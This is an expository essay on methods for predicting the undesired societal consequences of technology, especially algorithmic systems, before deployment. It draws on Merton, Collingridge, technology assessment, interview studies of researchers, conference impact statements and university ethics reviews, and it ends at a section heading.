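# Predicting the undesired societal consequences of technology before deployment

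## What it means to predict a harmful consequence

Predicting the undesired societal consequences of a technology means working out, before deployment, what harm it may do to people and society. A system is deployed when it begins to affect people outside the team that builds and tests it. The problem exists for any technology, but most recent discussion concerns algorithmic systems, meaning software that makes, ranks or recommends decisions about people, together with the people and rules around it. Lenders use such systems to approve mortgages, employers to sift applications, and social media companies to choose what each user sees.

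Technology developers have mostly dealt with harm after it happened. The Australian government meant its Robodebt programme to streamline the recovery of welfare debts, but the programme caused severe psychological distress. Benbya, Strich and Trieu (2025) cite this case in *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research*, a review of their field, information systems, which studies how people and organisations adopt and use information technology and how it changes them. They searched the field's leading journals up to November 2024 and found 15 papers whose main subject was an unintended consequence, four of them about algorithmic systems. They complain that researchers, too, typically examine such consequences only after they appear in practice.

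Builders may do so little to predict harmful consequences because they lack methods, because they have no evidence that their methods work, or because they have no reason to try. Telling these explanations apart requires some terms, a few of which are older than the electronic computer.

### Merton's unanticipated consequences

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton wrote that, strictly speaking, the consequences of an action are only those things that would not have occurred without it. This standard is demanding because, to say that a hiring program reduced the number of women a firm hired, we have to know how many it would have hired without the program. Merton conceded that in practice consequences result from the interplay between an action and the conditions around it. Consequences can also be welcome or unwelcome,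 and the undesirable ones are those that harm people or society.

Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. One is ignorance, which *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) breaks down into outcomes that nobody can predict with certainty, situations with too many interacting factors, and doubt about what sort of knowledge is relevant. Another is error. People misjudge the situation, overlook available courses of action, or assume that what worked before will work again. A team that moves a scoring model from one city to another without retesting it makes this last mistake.

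Merton's third cause was the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider other consequences. Basic values can have the same effect when people do what their principles require without asking what will follow. Merton's example was Protestant asceticism, whose hard work and thrift produced the wealth that later undermined it. His last cause was the self-defeating prediction, a forecast that changes the behaviour it describes. Marx forecast the growing misery of workers, and Merton thought this forecast had helped spur the labour movement, which then slowed the process Marx had described.

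Better methods could reduce ignorance and some kinds of error, but they would do little about immediate interest, where people could have looked further and preferred not to. Self-defeating prediction is a different problem because it makes forecasts harder to check later. If a team forecasts that a ranking system will spread rumours and changes the ranking in time, the rumours don't spread and the forecast looks wrong.

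### Unintended and unanticipated

Merton's title used "unanticipated", which later writers mostly replaced with "unintended", as if the two words were synonyms. But builders can foresee an effect they don't intend. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller and warns the patient not to drive, because the doctor expects the drug to cause drowsiness but doesn't intend it to.

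Combining the two distinctions gives four categories, one of which must be empty. The traffic examples below come from Parvin and Pollock, and the hospital example comes from a study that Andrews quotes.

| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | A city's central traffic-control system clears a path for ambulances | Empty: nobody can aim at an effect they have not thought of |
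| **Unintended** | The same system makes mass surveillance possible | Patient deaths rise after a hospital introduces a computerised ordering system meant to reduce medical error |

An inventor who hopes for a result while thinking it improbable has still foreseen it as a possibility, so a result cannot be both intended and unanticipated. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) reason the same way in *That's important, but*, for which they interviewed 20 computer science researchers about their habits. They treat every unanticipated effect as unintended, though an unintended effect may be anticipated.

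Parvin and Pollock write about effects that people foresee, do not want, and accept. They describe a scholar and a colleague discussing "smart cities", which use sensors and central computing to run urban services. One is delighted by the prospect of clearing traffic for ambulances. His colleague raises surveillance, the risk that a hack or breakdown would spread across the city, and the environmental and labour impacts of all those sensors. She also asks how a faster ambulance helps a patient who then waits for hours at the hospital. "Sure," he replies. "There are always unintended consequences." When she presses him, he says that these are policy issues and that hospitals have a separate budget.

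Parvin and Pollock argue that people use the word "unintended" to excuse effects that were foreseeable. Because it has replaced "unanticipated", listeners take it to mean that nobody could have known, and they overlook effects that somebody knew about and went ahead with anyway. A designer can then agree that a concern is real and leave it to an ethics board or a legislature to deal with afterwards. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick", in which the designer claims authority over a small technical domain and powerlessness over everything else, so that giving up responsibility looks like modesty. They add that people seem quite ready to take credit for side effects that turn out well.

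The coffee-shop scene is a composite of the two scholars' encounters, so it cannot show how common the manoeuvre is. Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) are more charitable in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium. They assume that very few harms are deliberate and that most result from a failure to recognise them before deployment. But their conclusion is close to Parvin and Pollock's. Many harms, they write, are "willfully unforeseen", because a thorough analysis would have identified them, but nobody did one and organisations had incentives not to. They hold builders responsible for the harms they should have foreseen as well as those they did.

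That position depends on the idea of a foreseeable consequence, an effect that a competent inquiry before deployment would have found, whether or not anyone made the inquiry. The definition depends heavily on what counts as competent, because after the fact most harms look as though someone could have seen them coming. The scholar in the coffee shop had reasonable worries, but she did not say which of them would come true or how bad the harm would be.

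### Prediction and anticipation

Anticipating a technology's effects means working out which ones could plausibly occur, so as to prepare for them, without saying which will. A prediction is a claim that a certain effect will occur, or will occur with a given probability, and someone can later check it. For example, "Automated lending could widen inequality" is an anticipation, while "Within a year of launch, this system will cut the share of loans going to the city's poorest districts by at least two percentage points" is a prediction.

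Andrews makes nearly the same distinction. In his usage, prediction identifies the single most likely future, forecasting attaches a date to it, and foresight works through several plausible futures so that people can manage what follows. The responsible innovation movement in science policy firmly favors foresight. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that its proponents want to explore possibilities rather than make predictions.

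That modesty is reasonable. Andrews points out that decades of investment in data and models have made people good at predicting tomorrow's weather but not next month's, and that forecasts of tomorrow's stock prices are still far off despite all the effort put into them. Some of the uncertainty comes from how other people will respond, and better data won't remove it.

Listing harms that might happen, instead of predicting which ones will, makes a method harder to evaluate. A record of predictions can show whether the method behind them is any good, because predictions can turn out to be wrong. A list of twenty things that might go wrong is very hard to refute, since none of them has to happen, so it gives a manager little help in deciding whether the exercise was worth a month of the team's time.

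### Harm to a user and harm to a society

Some harms, such as a wrong dose or a leaked password, fall on one identifiable person. The victim can often notice the harm, and a tester can often reproduce the fault. A societal consequence is a change in how a group, an institution or a whole population fares, and it may not be visible to any individual. Benbya and colleagues recount that the sociologist Patrick Baert made this distinction the first of five dimensions in his 1991 scheme for classifying unintended consequences.

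Bliss and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which will probably use less energy per mile than cars with human drivers but could raise total emissions if they lead people to travel more. If, for illustration, they used 20 per cent less energy per mile and total mileage grew by 30 per cent, energy use would rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). More generally, a proportional saving of *s* per mile becomes an overall increase once mileage grows by more than *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 25 per cent for a 20 per cent saving. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

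Every passenger in this example rides in an efficient car and has no reason to complain. Even a thorough test of a single car would not reveal the problem, which is how far everyone travels. The people harmed include indirect stakeholders, whom a system affects although they do not use it. Automated mortgage approval can work in a similar way. According to Bliss and colleagues, lenders who deployed it understood how it could raise their profits but not how it could increase inequality in access to credit. Refused applicants see only their own refusals, so only someone who can compare thousands of decisions can see the inequality.

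The benefits of innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and easy to assign to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared (*Social Control of Technological Risks*, UCLA Law Review), so builders hear about the benefits first.

### The Collingridge dilemma

If an effect appears only once a great many people use a technology, waiting to observe it means waiting until the technology is that widely used. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, turned this point into a general argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the steps of that argument.

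To avoid a harm, someone must know that the technology has, or will have, the harmful effect, and it must be possible to change the technology to prevent it. Early on, the technology is easy to change because little else depends on its design, but its social effects have yet to appear, so nobody knows what to change. As its use spreads, other technologies are built around it, until changing it means changing them too. By the time the harm is obvious, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

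Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the problem of leaded petrol or the scale of air pollution. Today its ill effects are well known, but very little about it is easy to change.

Collingridge thought that attempts at early prediction were doomed to fail. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. He also wanted them to keep several technical options open, a point Genus and Stirling stress. Releasing a system in stages is based on much the same reasoning.

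Croy's objection to this advice seems to me to be the strongest point anyone makes against Collingridge.

Keeping a technology correctable costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody knew enough to foresee air pollution or to price a programme for monitoring it. Croy argues that under complete ignorance, a developer may as well choose at random. Correctability is worth paying for only if somebody can predict, at least roughly, that the mistakes will be serious. Croy also argues that ignorance is not usually complete, and the effects of most technologies are partly predictable. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the effects of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about those of the petrol car.

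*Social Control of Technological Risks* partly maps that middle. The dilemma has proved mild where a new technology causes damage in a familiar way, such as by releasing a known pollutant, and manageable in fields like civil aviation, where engineers build in layers of precaution and a few competent organisations run the system. It remains severe where the risk depends heavily on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. Many algorithmic systems fit both of these descriptions. Yet some of their harms are already well known, as the scholar in the coffee shop said of surveillance and widening disparities, so ignorance is a poor excuse for failing to predict them.

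The other half of the dilemma applies even to software, which a company can rewrite overnight, because the businesses and habits that have formed around a system remain after the code changes. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that correcting an error after release costs 30 times as much as correcting it during design. That figure covers faults in programs, not social harm.

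### Technology assessment

Governments were trying to get this kind of early knowledge before Collingridge described the difficulty. The practice became known as technology assessment, and the best-known body doing it was the Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress established in 1972 to give it early indications of the probable good and bad effects of new technologies. Legislators had complained that they depended on experts from the executive branch, or on the scientists who would spend the money. In the same year, according to Technology and Society's *If a Colleague Asks* (2021), the first issue of an engineers' newsletter included a call for better means of "predicting and evaluating the impact of technology on society". The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress cut off its funding in 1995, amid a wider drive to shrink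 government. Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records that many readers found its work balanced and authoritative, while critics called it slow, sometimes biased, and a duplicate of what other bodies did. Some also faulted it for identifying ethical and social implications inconsistently.

Congress never repealed the law that established the office. It directed its audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office, to take on some of the work, and that agency produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Members have tried several times to bring the old office back. Will (2026) reported the most recent attempt, a bill, in November in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that technology assessment in general has rarely guided collective decisions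 in advance, and has tended to drift towards easier questions or become mere procedure. The American office advised legislators on whether to fund or regulate a technology, not the engineers who could still have changed a design cheaply.

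## Why computer scientists react instead of predicting

Many systems begin as research projects in university or company laboratories, when their designs are still easy to change. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten research-intensive North American universities to learn whether researchers think about possible harm at that stage. Half were professors, and half were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. All did applied work that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. Nine had already released a public product, and all had some industry experience, so they had more reason than most academics to think about what happens after release.

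Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said that their research had had unintended consequences once they tested or deployed it. The interviewers' definition included good effects as well as bad, so this is not a count of harms. All 20 thought that researchers should consider such consequences throughout a project, but none did so proactively. Ten admitted spending too little time on the question, and four admitted spending none.

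Instead, the researchers reacted to problems after they appeared. One put a research prototype online, expecting few visitors, but the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it misbehave. The researcher spent nights debugging it, answered critics on Twitter and finally issued a disclaimer. Another changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project. Thirteen of the 18 said that such an experience had affected their later decisions. Some adjusted the project or called in an expert, and three dropped a project or an idea.

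Before release, the researchers discussed possible harms mostly by chance, when someone in a lab meeting had a doubt. One doctoral student recalled an adviser who, apparently without a formal method, rejected an idea at the outset because people could misuse it. Otherwise, the researchers thought ahead only when a form required it, such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement.

Do and colleagues identify the lack of a formal method as one of two main barriers. Interviewees wanted guidelines on when to worry, which outside expert to consult and how much evaluation is enough before a public release. They also wanted to learn from other people's mistakes, but researchers rarely document these. Two interviewees who discovered unintended consequences after publication said they could not amend their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new work.

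The other barrier is the pressure to publish quickly. One professor complained that some machine learning researchers can start a project and finish a paper within three months. Pausing to consider social effects slows researchers down and does little to advance their careers. Do and colleagues interpret this as an example of what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want an intended result so much that they ignore other consequences.

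### Four ways of passing on the responsibility

The interviewees also had reasons for thinking that predicting consequences was someone else's job, or that their own project did not need it. Some knew colleagues who left social effects to policymakers. Students assumed that experienced advisers would spot any problems, while several professors assumed that students had learned to do so in ethics courses.

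Good intentions were another reason researchers did not try to predict harm. One researcher, whose work aimed to mitigate an existing problem, saw little sense in worrying about the harm that work might do. Others believed their prototypes were too obscure for anyone to misuse, although none could say at what stage a project would become important enough to examine.

The remaining reason was that several interviewees mistakenly relied on institutional review boards, which must approve research on human subjects at American universities, to catch harmful consequences. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that under federal rules, the boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board may ask whether the volunteers in a face-recognition study consented, but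 not what the police might later do with the program. Many boards also decline to review AI projects that involve no human subjects.

Repealing that rule might not change much. *Pushing the Limits* (Gold and Purves, 2026) examined the ethics policies of 22 leading British universities, which are not subject to the rule, and found that most still frame ethical risk in terms of human participants and data. Thirteen mentioned the environment, but often without making clear how much harm would call for a review.

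Do and colleagues interviewed twenty people chosen for their applied work, so the interviews cannot show how common these habits are in computer science. They also warn that interviewees may have exaggerated their concern because they feared blame. If so, the interviewees' admission that they did not look ahead is more believable.

### Researchers inside companies

Researchers who work for technology companies are closer to the product, which might make them more careful. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 current or former industry researchers from 12 companies in the summer of 2023. Many began to ask what could go wrong once they knew a product team would use their work.

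Researchers often didn't know whether a product would include their work. One who worked on making mobile apps accessible said that non-disclosure agreements between teams kept researchers from finding out. Others said they lost control of their work once a product team took it over. Many concluded that preventing harm was the product team's responsibility.

Some computer scientists noticed possible harms but kept quiet. A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm worried about its misuse, especially by users under 18, but said nothing because the manager was so excited about the project. Another said earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from mentioning possible harms to their managers. Speaking up did not always help. One development team disregarded guidelines its research colleagues had suggested when it built facial recognition into tools for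 the company's own workers.

All but two of the 25 researchers confused the effects of their research on society with the ethics of carrying it out, such as protecting participants' privacy. Even sociologists and specialists in responsible AI made this mistake. Companies did little to correct it. One researcher's team held formal sessions to brainstorm a project's benefits and documented the results, but left the harms to spontaneous conversation.

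### Tools, knowledge, incentives and commercial interest

At least four explanations are compatible with these interviews, and each points to a different remedy.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing methods | Researchers who get a usable tool will find harms and keep using it | Checklists, templates, collections of past cases |
| Missing knowledge of society | Researchers will foresee technical faults but overlook effects on institutions and on people unlike themselves | Social scientists and affected people in the project |
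| Missing incentives | Researchers will do what a funder or reviewer requires and then stop, even if they know of a harm | Conditions on funding, publication and promotion |
| Commercial interest in not looking | Employees will see harms but stay silent, or managers will overrule them | Outside review, protection for employees who speak up, legal duties |

Deng and colleagues ran a small test of the first of these remedies. Together with their interviewees and 16 specialists in impact assessment, they designed a template of 16 questions. Researchers use it to describe the intended uses of their work, then the people it might affect, the possible harms and a plan for reducing them. Fifteen research interns at a large technology company had a week to complete the template for a current project, and spent 81 minutes on it on average. One had assumed that technology to assist blind people could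 do no harm, but found some unintended effects while completing the template and planned to update the design. Other tools may be quicker. Six researchers who tried *BLIP* (2024), an online catalogue of undesirable consequences, found several that were relevant to their own projects in less than 15 minutes on average.

So methods do seem to help people who use them. All 15 interns would recommend the template to others, but eight did not agree that they would use it again. One said it was too long to fill in voluntarily alongside other work, but that a project meeting about it would be reason enough to do so. The trial had no comparison group, and Deng and colleagues did not analyse the interns' answers, so it shows what the interns thought of the template but not how good their forecasts were.

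Product designers can already use packs of prompts, such as the Envisioning Cards and the Tarot Cards of Tech, to think about the effects of their products, but none of the 20 academics reported using them. These tools take time and do not always suit research. Do and colleagues add that people have often just assumed such methods work, and that evaluating them may be difficult. A busy researcher has little reason to spend an afternoon on a method that nobody has shown to work.

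A lack of knowledge about society may explain which harms people miss. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that AI developers report with harms recorded in the news. Discrimination and toxicity make up over 44 per cent of the reported risks, and model failures and limitations another 37 per cent. These two categories account for only 51 per cent of the recorded harms, so about half of the harms fall into categories that make up less than a fifth of the reported risks.

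News reports are an imperfect measure of harm because they seldom cover slow harms to a whole society. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 4 per cent of the harms in the news, but 18 per cent of the risks that researchers identified. Any comparison based on news reports may therefore understate such harms.

The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022), a report by a committee of American experts, calls for computer scientists to draw on the social sciences and work with other disciplines. It argues that a more diverse group is more likely to notice mistaken assumptions. Bliss and colleagues similarly believe that affected communities can easily see many harms that builders, who may never meet those communities, cannot see. One of the committee's examples is the third-party cookie, a small marker that follows a user around the web. Stanford HAI's *Computer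 Scientists Can't Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought* (2022) recounts that the cookie's designers wanted to make online shopping easier, and that data harvesters soon used it to track people. John Hennessy, a committee member and the chairman of Google's parent company, thinks that if researchers had considered privacy at the outset, they could have built in more protection before cookies became a standard.

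More knowledge of society would not have helped computer scientists predict consequences in some of the cases that Deng and colleagues describe. The sociologists they interviewed were as confused as the other interviewees about what a societal impact is, and the researcher with the face-swapping algorithm already knew enough to worry about teenagers.

That researcher's silence could reflect either missing incentives or commercial interest, which are easy to confuse. When incentives are missing, nobody gains by looking for harm, whereas a commercial interest means somebody could lose if harm is found, since a known harm can delay a launch or reduce revenue. Bliss and colleagues describe both. Companies reward people for writing code and universities reward publications and grants, so few people have a reason to dwell on what could go wrong. But a business unit that wants to make money from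 users' data has a reason to oppose a design that collects none without their consent.

Commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation, because the university researchers, who had less to sell, did not look ahead either. Company researchers even paid more attention to harm when they expected their work to lead to a product, the opposite of what a simple version of this theory predicts. Commercial interest better explains what happened afterwards, when people stayed silent or product teams ignored their advice. But this evidence comes only from researchers, not from the managers and product teams they describe. Organisations do sometimes refuse to build a system or abandon one. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines why, and lists ethical concerns among the factors, including fears of job losses and objections to uses such as weapons.

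A lack of incentives explains the widest range of the evidence, including why academics thought ahead only when they had to and why 16 of the 25 industry researchers began to consider a conference's impact statement only close to the deadline. A specialist who works on impact assessments at a company told Deng and colleagues that the assessments improved drastically once researchers learned that their managers and some senior executives would read them. Presumably the researchers did better work because they had a stronger incentive, rather than because they had learned much more about society.

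### Impact statements at conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave authors some incentive to think ahead by requiring every paper to discuss its broader impact, including possible good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and official guidance on writing it was limited, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021).

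The requirement had little force because the conference did not reject papers solely for their statements, although reviewers could flag a paper over ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

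*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) assembled all 1,898 statements from that year, while Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 closely. The statements covered privacy, labour and the environment, among other topics, with varying detail and certainty. Deng and colleagues conclude from the larger analysis that researchers struggled with the task and that their reflections and proposed remedies were uneven in quality. Do and colleagues note that, in both analyses, researchers rarely said who should prevent the harm, and those who did tended to call for action without accepting any personal responsibility.

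NeurIPS relaxed the requirement in 2021 by replacing the separate statement with a question about negative societal impact in a longer checklist on responsible research. The checklist was supposed to give authors more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS still has a paper checklist in 2026, and several other AI conferences have introduced similar requirements. Researchers in both interview studies were unimpressed. An academic called the impact statement a bandage on a deeper wound and doubted that most reviewers seriously considered it, and an industry researcher said that colleagues treated such requirements as mere checklists.

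Researchers can study whether reviewers' criticism changes the research at another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Its reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review, and it publishes the reviews even of papers it rejects. The number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compares the submitted and public versions of 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared in public.

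Nishi and colleagues found no change related to the reviewer's concern in 217 cases. In another 153, the authors mainly changed how they discussed the concern. Only 76 papers, or 17 per cent, had different methods or procedures, such as a new safety evaluation or a dataset without personal identifiers. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

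A lack of methods does not easily explain this result. The authors did not need a tool to find the problem, because a reviewer had pointed it out, yet most left the research unchanged once that reviewer had no more power over it. There are more innocent explanations, however. By that stage a team has usually collected its data and run most of its experiments. In most of the 25 histories, only one reviewer out of three to five had raised the concern, and some authors thought the reviewer had misunderstood. Flags also cover matters such as consent, which do not involve predicting effects on society.

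The 17 per cent could be too low or too high as a measure of the flags' influence. It leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, but it includes changes they might have made anyway. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, so that new reviewers know about them. They also propose an ethics review before the full paper, while the authors can still change the study.

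### Ethics review as a condition of funding

Stanford University has tried reviewing projects even earlier. Since 2020, researchers who win certain grants there have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they receive the money. Stanford CASBS, the university's centre for behavioural sciences, says this is because projects are still open to change at that point, and because a funding condition reaches everybody, while a voluntary scheme would attract only people who already care.

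Applicants describe the risks of their project to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They then say what principles researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and how their own design applies them. After the funder chooses the proposals it likes, at least two academics from different fields read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and send comments. The panel includes anthropologists, philosophers and doctors as well as computer scientists. It either clears the project or asks for a reply, and it can recommend that the funder refuse the grant. The process therefore gives researchers an incentive to predict harms, a rough method for doing so and some knowledge of society.

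Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, describe a proposal for AI tutors. Panellists noticed that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term could do best by concentrating on those likely to stay anyway, and would then neglect those most likely to drop out, who tend to be poorer. They also asked whether the tutors would become an excuse to replace teachers. In response, the team proposing the tutors promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system on diverse groups and consult experts in educational equity.

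In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a reply from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. In a survey of researchers, 58 per cent said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

The survey went to the lead researchers on the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. If the review influenced none of the others, the share influenced would be about 38 per cent. Bernstein and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not know the researchers' attitudes beforehand and that a few had applied partly because of the review. Even so, 38 to 58 per cent is well above the 17 per cent of resubmitted ICLR papers with real changes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first comes from researchers' own accounts and the second from reading papers, but the difference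 is what one would expect if early review works better than late review.

By November 2024 the process had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers, according to a submission by the review's staff and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). No later totals appear to be public. The most common risks in the institute's projects were bias (80 per cent of projects), deliberate misuse (61 per cent) and worsening inequality (60 per cent). One team that planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised from the examples in the form that someone could use its tool to develop poisons. The institute and the review's staff urged the US National Science Foundation, which already asks applicants how their work will benefit society, to ask about harm as well.

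The review does little to encourage prediction in the strict sense. In the early rounds, applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers sensibly began to require a plan for reducing it. But these plans cannot show whether the panel worried about the right harms, and the 58 per cent figure measures influence on designs, not harm avoided.

### The PEACE project

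The University of Washington's computer science school chose a gentler approach. In *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations*, Pang, Grossman and colleagues (2023) object that most existing efforts concentrate on AI and leave the work to one person, usually whoever submits the paper or proposal. They also think conference statements come too late. Their alternative is PEACE (Proactively Exploring and Addressing Consequences and Ethics), which is supported by a National Science Foundation grant.

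The plan centres on a report that a research team starts early and updates as the project develops, much as scientists in some fields register a study's design in advance. Researchers also get case studies of past harm, brainstorming aids and access to an ethics board. The plan covers every branch of computer science and everyone from undergraduates to professors, in a school with more than 90 faculty members.

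Pang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier interview study, recognised that these tools would probably fail without incentives, and called their approach "more carrot than stick". They planned to encourage people to include the report in their annual reviews and to offer prizes for the most thorough and reflective reports. Unlike at Stanford, nobody loses a grant by ignoring the report. The interns were reluctant to reuse Deng and colleagues' template, which suggests that take-up could be a problem, although an annual review may matter more to people than a one-week trial.

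When Pang and colleagues announced the project, they said they did not know whether researchers would adopt it or whether it would work elsewhere, and promised to report results over the next few years. No evaluation of the whole scheme appears to have been published by late 2026. It would be useful to compare Stanford's compulsory review with Washington's voluntary one, especially if someone counted how many projects at each changed their design and then followed the projects to see which feared harms occurred.

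## What information systems research proposes

Information systems researchers tend to encounter a system later than computer scientists, who usually know it best while they are building it. The researchers study it after, for example, a hospital has told its nurses to use it or a call centre has started using it to schedule staff. They interview the people who work with the software and often follow an organisation for months or years. The discipline's claim to help with prediction is based on this experience, because someone who has studied many systems in use should have a better idea of where the next one will cause trouble.

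Benbya and colleagues argue that unintended consequences are not inherently unforeseeable and often result from too little reasoning at an early stage. Markus and Mentzer (2014) argued that researchers should learn about a technology's possible harm to society in time to prevent or reduce it. *Implications for Futures* (Barata, da Cunha and de Figueiredo, 2019) quotes Markus and Mentzer's view that the discipline's social scientists have a special part to play, because they can do "big picture" studies for designers who each work on one of many components.

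But the discipline has mostly studied systems from the sponsor's point of view. Most of its members work in business schools, and *Compassionate Digital Innovation* (Ciriello, Mathiassen and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 659 articles in its top journals, 90 per cent of which focused narrowly on economic benefits to the system's sponsor. Researchers with this focus may learn little about harm to anyone else.

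### Four theories of how consequences arise

Benbya and colleagues list four theories that information systems researchers have used to explain unintended effects, mostly after they occurred. A developer can turn each theory into a check to run before launch.

Researchers who use adaptive structuration theory compare the structures that a technology provides with those that emerge when people use it. A structure is a rule or resource that shapes what people do, such as a reward for posting. For example, some online platforms about cosmetic medicine paid users to contribute more. Contributions often stayed the same or fell, because the rule that typically emerged among users was to do only the minimum that the reward required. Testing whether the payments arrive would not reveal this problem. Before launch, a builder could instead write down the behaviour that each feature should encourage,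 give a prototype to several different groups and watch what they do with it.

Sociotechnical theory holds that a technical system and its psychological, cultural and economic surroundings jointly produce outcomes. For example, software that gives doctors more information about risks can improve their decisions. It can also expose them to legal claims, and some doctors respond with defensive medicine, choosing treatment partly to protect themselves. Testers would find no fault in the software, and the effect might not occur in a country with different liability laws. Builders who apply the theory therefore have to examine the laws, pay and working habits around a system at each new site.

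A technology can affect people far removed from it. Ciriello and colleagues describe how banks and government agencies moved their services online, then sent people who could not cope to public libraries. The libraries in effect became welfare providers, without adequate funding. Librarians are indirect stakeholders in online banking, but a bank would probably not invite them to test its website.

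In complex systems theory, unexpected outcomes emerge from interactions among many different agents who depend on one another and adapt. One study in the review examined online communities where people and software moderated posts together. Harassment fell inside the moderated community, but it rose against outsiders and in neighbouring communities, and fewer people contributed to the moderated one. A builder who measured only harassment on the moderated site would have judged the system a success. The lesson is to list everyone who might react to the system, ask where they could go instead, and measure what happens there too. Studying each group on its own may not reveal effects that come from their interaction, which is the usual argument for simulation.

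The remaining theory concerns affordances, the possibilities for action that an object offers a particular user. A button that copies text lets a hurried doctor reuse yesterday's notes. Consequences depend on which of these possibilities people act on. In a study of electronic health records, Trocin and colleagues found that users responded by flexing, bypassing, avoiding or reorganising around the system. The first three responses had undesirable results, while reorganising had desirable ones. So a builder should list what the system allows each group to do and work out what follows if they do something else or don't use it at all. Teams easily overlook non-use because a specification describes how people will use the product.

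The theories overlap, so a nurse who works around a badly designed record system could serve as an example for any of them. A more serious weakness for prediction is that they explain where consequences come from without implying which ones will occur. A complexity theorist can explain why harassment moved to neighbouring communities, but could have explained a fall in harassment everywhere just as easily. According to another concept in information systems research, the duality of technology, the same technology can have different effects in different settings at the same time. If that is right, experience at one hospital is an uncertain guide to the next. The theories therefore help with anticipation more than with prediction, but knowing where to look is still useful to a team that would otherwise test only whether the software runs.

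### What the discipline has learned so far

For their review, Benbya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts in the discipline's leading journals for nine phrases, such as "unintended consequences" and "unexpected outcomes", and found 72 papers. After reading the abstracts, they concluded that 31 papers did not study unintended consequences of information technology, 28 reported them as supplementary findings, and 15 had them as the main subject. These counts add up to 74, so either two papers were counted twice or one of the numbers is wrong, but 15 is about a fifth of either total.

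The choice of search terms matters more. Benbya and colleagues criticize scholars for using "perverse effects", "latent functions" and "dark side" interchangeably with "unintended consequences", but they did not search for those terms. Their count of 15 papers is therefore a minimum, because some researchers study harm under another name. For example, the editorial *Thinking responsibly about responsible AI and 'the dark side' of AI* introduces a special issue on the negative effects of AI. The editorial still supports the general complaint, since it describes a field dominated by studies of technology's positive power.

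Besides the four papers on algorithmic systems, the 15 include four on digital health, three on cybersecurity and four on other subjects. Their findings are hard to combine because many of the papers do not define an unintended consequence, and most of the literature treats each consequence as an isolated event. Benbya and colleagues found a robust and explicit definition in only one paper, the study of health records by Trocin and colleagues. A builder can find a case in which moderation software pushed harassment elsewhere, but cannot find out how often this happens.

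Information systems researchers also tend to study consequences after they occur, though they want others to anticipate them. In *How the Future is Done* (2019), Hovorka and Peter write that unexpected outcomes often leave researchers to perform "research autopsies", and that business academics wait for something to change before they study it. Such studies can help predict the effects of later technologies, but only if somebody collects the findings.

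### Unintended by whom, in relation to what, and for whom

Benbya and colleagues propose a set of guiding questions to make findings easier to compare. They mention 22 questions in their conclusion, but their table contains only 20 because the numbering skips 14 and 21. Three of the questions are central to their argument.

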